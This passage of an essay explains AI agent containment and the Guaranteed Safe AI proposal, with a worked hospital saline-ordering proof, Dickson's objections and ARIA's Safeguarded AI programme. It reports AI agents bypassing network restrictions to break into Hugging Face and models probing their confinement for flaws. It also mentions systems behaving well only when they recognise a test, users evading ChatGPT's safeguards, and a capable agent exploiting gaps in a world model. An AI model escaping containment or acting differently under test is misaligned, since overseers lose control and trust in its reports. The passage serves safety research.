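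Part of this advantage came from error messages that explained how to comply. With generic messages, the figure fell to 27, although the kernel detected almost as many violations. ActPlane also wrongly interfered in 18 of 76 legitimate runs, mostly because the translated rules were too broad.

*ClawLess* (2026) enforces a formal policy by mapping it to system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. This mapping is difficult because Linux has pairs of calls that do almost the same thing, and the permission a call needs can depend on its arguments. An incomplete mapping could block one way of performing an action but leave another open.

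*Flowsh* (2026) instead checks the effects of shell commands. It holds back file changes until they pass the policy and checks network requests before forwarding them. Its file labels persist between sessions, a protection that ChatGPT's memory lacked. But someone must still decide who the policy allows to receive the report, which is as hard as deriving any other policy from a request.

Even a check that inspects the right action may not verify whose data the action affects. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, describes an agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not "whose reservation it could act on". A sandbox can limit which services the agent reaches, but the reservation service still has to check whether the agent is acting for the right customer.

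### Models that look for flaws

A capable model might find a flaw in whatever confines it, however carefully the operator chooses the level. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses this objection and cites a September 2026 post by the cryptographer Matthew Green. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after a shared service let them bypass their network restrictions. The bypass was a failure of complete mediation.

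The paper replies that such failures show the need to apply the principles across the whole system, including shared services and indirect routes, and do not prove that containment is impossible. It also lists three advantages of explicit policies: people can trace a decision to a written rule, software can check the rules against a specification, and operators can tighten a policy without losing earlier protections. A new policy that permits only a subset of the actions the old one permitted still blocks everything the old one blocked, provided that enforcement stays correct.

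This answers only part of the objection, because the three advantages concern the policy, and a capable model may attack the software that enforces it. The paper concedes that this software is hard to build and validate, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. The reply is more convincing for a small, verified component such as seL4, where an attacker would have to break one of the proof's assumptions or find a weakness the proof doesn't cover. A mainstream operating system is much larger and has no such proof, so a model searching for flaws has far more code to search.

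## Guaranteed Safe AI: the proposal to prove that actions are harmless

The systems described so far control which calls an agent may make, but they don't guarantee what happens as a result. A gateway can stop a hospital's purchasing agent from placing an order above 2,000, but it can't ensure that the hospital never runs out of saline, because that also depends on patients, suppliers and roads. Proving that an action is harmless requires a mathematical model of how it affects the world.

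*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems that come with proofs that their actions are harmless. It argues that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. ChatGPT's developers tested it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave well in a test only because it recognises that it is being tested.

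### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. A world model describes what could happen after each action. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable and how likely the unacceptable ones are allowed to be. A verifier shows that the agent meets the specification if the world model is right.

In the formal definition, the world model *m* takes the current state *s* and an action *a*, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some uncertainties have no known probabilities. For example, a world model can list the things a person might do without estimating how likely each one is, and the proof must hold for all of them. The specification ψ gives a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident, for the agent's strategy π in *m*. The verifier calculates or bounds ψ(π, *m*),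 and the system qualifies if the result is within an agreed range.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
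| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
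| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
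| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal requires a verifier at level 8 or above. The earlier proof about company email addresses comes close to the seemingly impossible level 5 for world models, because the monitor refuses outside addresses whatever happens in the rest of the world. Claims about physical harm are rarely independent of the rest of the world in this way.

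### Ordering saline for a hospital

Suppose an agent orders bags of saline for a hospital every evening. An invented world model might make these assumptions:

- **Use:** patients need between 0 and 40 bags a day. The world model gives no probabilities within this range.
- **Delivery:** each order arrives by the next morning with a probability of at least 0.99, whatever happened on earlier nights. If it doesn't arrive, the supplier cancels it.
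- **Stock:** the hospital has 80 bags on the first morning.

The specification allows at most a 0.5% probability that any patient will go without saline in the next 30 days. To meet this limit, a software monitor accepts an order only if it would bring the stock to at least 80 bags. If the agent has not placed such an order by 6 pm, a simple backup program places one. The backup is necessary because the monitor can only refuse orders and cannot make the agent place one.

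The proof has four steps:

1. After a successful delivery, the hospital has at least 80 bags in the morning and at least 40 in the evening.
2. If the next delivery fails, the remaining 40 bags are enough for the following day.
3. The hospital can therefore run out only after two failed deliveries in a row. A period of 30 days includes 29 nights, which form 28 pairs of consecutive nights.
4. Both deliveries in a pair fail with a probability of at most 0.01², so the probability of a shortage is at most 28 × 0.01² = 0.28%.

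This meets the specification, whatever the language model does.

Suppose there is a national shortage and the agent orders 2,000 bags. The software accepts the order, and the hospital is even less likely to run out. But a dialysis clinic across town can no longer get any saline. The proof is still correct, because the specification covers only the hospital's patients. A cap on orders would prevent this particular harm. To rule out shortages at the clinic in general, the hospital would have to add the clinic's patients to the specification and the clinic's stock to the world model, and it may not have that information.

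The world model can also be wrong. It puts the risk of a failed delivery at 1% even if the previous one failed, but a flooded road may stay closed for days. If half of all failures were followed by another the next night, the same calculation would give a limit of 28 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 14%, fifty times as high.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for errors in the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved to meet its specification for *n* steps has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of meeting it in reality. If each step is a day and ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 97% for 30 days but only 69% for a year. Doubt about the world model then matters much more than the 0.28%, and someone has to estimate ε without a proof.

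### Hardware that demands a proof

Anyone who can alter the hospital's ordering software can bypass its check. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) therefore proposes that secure hardware refuse any action that lacks a valid proof. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, George Necula's idea from the 1990s of supplying a program with a proof that it meets a specification. As with the AI-written proofs about software libraries, nobody has to trust the AI, only the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

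Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending this check to physical actions through what they call provable contracts. A processor would not run a program, a DNA synthesis machine would not make a sequence, and a drone would not take off until the hardware had checked a proof of compliance. Terrorists who used AI to create and spread a virus would face such a check at every stage.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proving systems safe is the only way to get controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as people can. The argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. The paper reasons that, because computers have a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there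 must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

The theorem shows only that if a finite machine is safe and has a complete description, a proof of its safety exists, because one could check every state. That proof may be too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. The theorem also applies only to the description, so if the description leaves out floods, the hospital can have a valid proof and still run out of saline because of a flood.

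Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which makes weaker claims. It recommends combining proofs with testing and other methods, and says there may be other ways to get quantitative guarantees.

The 2023 paper predicts that most powerful deployed systems will not be neural networks. Instead, neural networks would discover algorithms, and other tools would convert these into ordinary code with proofs. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which a neural network had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the method as Python code, and a proof showed that the code adds any numbers correctly. Nobody has done this for a system as complex as a modern language model. Requiring a proof for each proposed action, as in the hospital example, avoids the need to extract code from the agent, which can remain a black box.

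### Are guarantees about the physical world possible?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used formal verification to check the landing software for internal flaws, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of it. The mathematical models engineers use to design bridges likewise produce estimates of failure rates, not guarantees.

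Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They recommend monitoring whether events match the model and switching to a backup system if they do not. The hospital could treat one missed delivery as a warning and order from a second supplier. They also propose approving a system only for a limited period, after which it needs a new proof.

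These measures would help, but the guarantee still depends on the world model. Dickson says the proponents hope for failure rates of effectively zero. This describes Tegmark and Omohundro better than the 2024 paper, whose definition accepts a limit on the probability of harm. Such a limit is useful mainly where people have good records of what goes wrong, as they may for saline deliveries.

### Complexity and missing data

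Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that verifies whether the risk from a given DNA sequence is below a set limit. According to Dickson, precisely predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

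A commenter on Dickson's post replies that the proponents had narrower aims, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. The 2024 paper includes this aim, but its example of screening sequences is as broad as Dickson says. The narrow version is much more realistic, though it would not stop someone from making a new pathogen.

Proponents can also make a world model conservative, so that it includes more possibilities than will occur. The proof then holds even if nobody knows exactly what will happen, but the system may refuse more harmless actions or cost more to run. To be safe through three failed deliveries in a row, the hospital needs 160 bags instead of 80, and no amount of stock is enough if its world model allows any number of failures.

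Even a good world model needs accurate data about the present, and the amount of data can be enormous. Dickson notes that a map of about a millionth of a human brain, which Google researchers completed in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Even simple data can be wrong. If the hospital's database lists 80 bags but 30 have expired, a single failed delivery could leave patients without saline. The hospital could allow for this by keeping 110 bags, but only if it knows the count is never off by more than 30.

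Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for people to build good world models. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan the system might choose. The system's ability to predict the world may also be contained in a neural network that nobody can audit.

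Dickson's last objection is that a machine's owner cannot easily tell whether it matches the machine described in the proof. The owner's machine might contain a faulty part or a back door, and a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, but they say that proving it would detect every possible attack is an unsolved problem.

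### Defining harm

The specification must also define harm. Dickson's example is a genuine photograph that misleads people when shown out of context. A rule against false images would allow it, and a rule against misleading ones would need a definition of "misleading".

Dalrymple and colleagues outline a formal definition based on cause and effect. Let *u*(*o*) be the value of an outcome *o*, from 0 to 1, and let *d* be a default value that represents what people could normally expect. An action *x* that leads to *o* causes harm if two conditions hold:

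- The outcome is worse than the default: *u*(*o*) < *d*.
- Some other action *x′* would have led to a better outcome *o′*: *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o′*).

In the saline example, *x* is the order for 2,000 bags and *x′* might be an order for 60. If *d* represents supplies in a normal year, the large order harmed the clinic's patients. But ordering 60 bags might then also count as harm, because ordering none would have left more for the clinic. If *d* represents what a clinic can expect during a shortage, perhaps neither order caused harm. The definition makes this disagreement precise, but people still have to choose *d*. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and acknowledge that it would be very difficult to apply in a complex world model.

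Proponents of guaranteed safe AI suggest narrower specifications for particular uses. A driverless car, for example, can have a rule against collisions even if nobody can define what it means to recognise every object correctly. Another option is a rule that is stricter than necessary. But a simple measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The better a system is at planning, the more accurate its specification has to be.

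### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple was its first director. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would let other AI systems act in safety-critical settings only with mathematical guarantees. It funded one strand on tools for writing world models and checking proofs, and planned others on machine learning and applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams joined the applications strand, which covered areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build consensus that powerful AI should operate only through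 gatekeepers.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to the tools and later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems to concentrate on cybersecurity. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new director, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

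The programme now aims to help large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. A further call for proposals opened in September. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* says the teams funded through this call will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they verify. Applicants in the first batch were due to hear the outcome on 30 November 2026, so these teams have not had time to produce results.

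So far, the programme has mostly produced groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to define common languages for world models, specifications and proofs. The project closest to the saline example, SAILS, studies drug supply chains. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply-chain processes. They are now working with companies to build and test products. ARIA's overview of the programme doesn't report any gatekeeper in use with a proved limit on physical harm.

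ARIA attributes its change of direction to the speed of AI progress, not to critics like Dickson. But the critics' objections are weaker in cybersecurity, because programs can be described much more exactly than hospitals or viruses. Ammann points to an earlier US military research programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a helicopter that carries people. As with the Mars rover, this was evidence about the software, not a guarantee against crashes. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices.

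### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Dickson expected AI to help write proofs but doubted that it would help much with world models and specifications before superintelligence arrived. The fall in the cost of proofs, described in the section on seL4, supports the expectation about proofs. It also largely answers the objection that verification takes too much expert labour, at least for software.

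Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to criticise a proposed specification or find cases where two versions disagree. A language model's criticism might well have prompted the hospital to consider whether its agent should be able to order 2,000 bags during a shortage. The hospital would still have to decide how much risk to the clinic is acceptable. Like Tolmach and Klaus, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions once proofs are easy to produce.

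The objections about the physical world mostly remain. A language model can write a world model and search old records for floods, but a proof cannot establish how often the road will flood next year, whether the bags on the shelf have expired, or whether a machine matches its description.

More capable AI could even make errors in the world model more dangerous. Suppose the hospital asks its agent to find the cheapest plan that passes the check. In the world model, every supplier delivers 99% of the time, but the cheapest supplier charges less because its only road often floods. A weak agent might never find this supplier, but a more capable one would find it, prove that the plan meets the specification and place the order, even though floods could stop the delivery.
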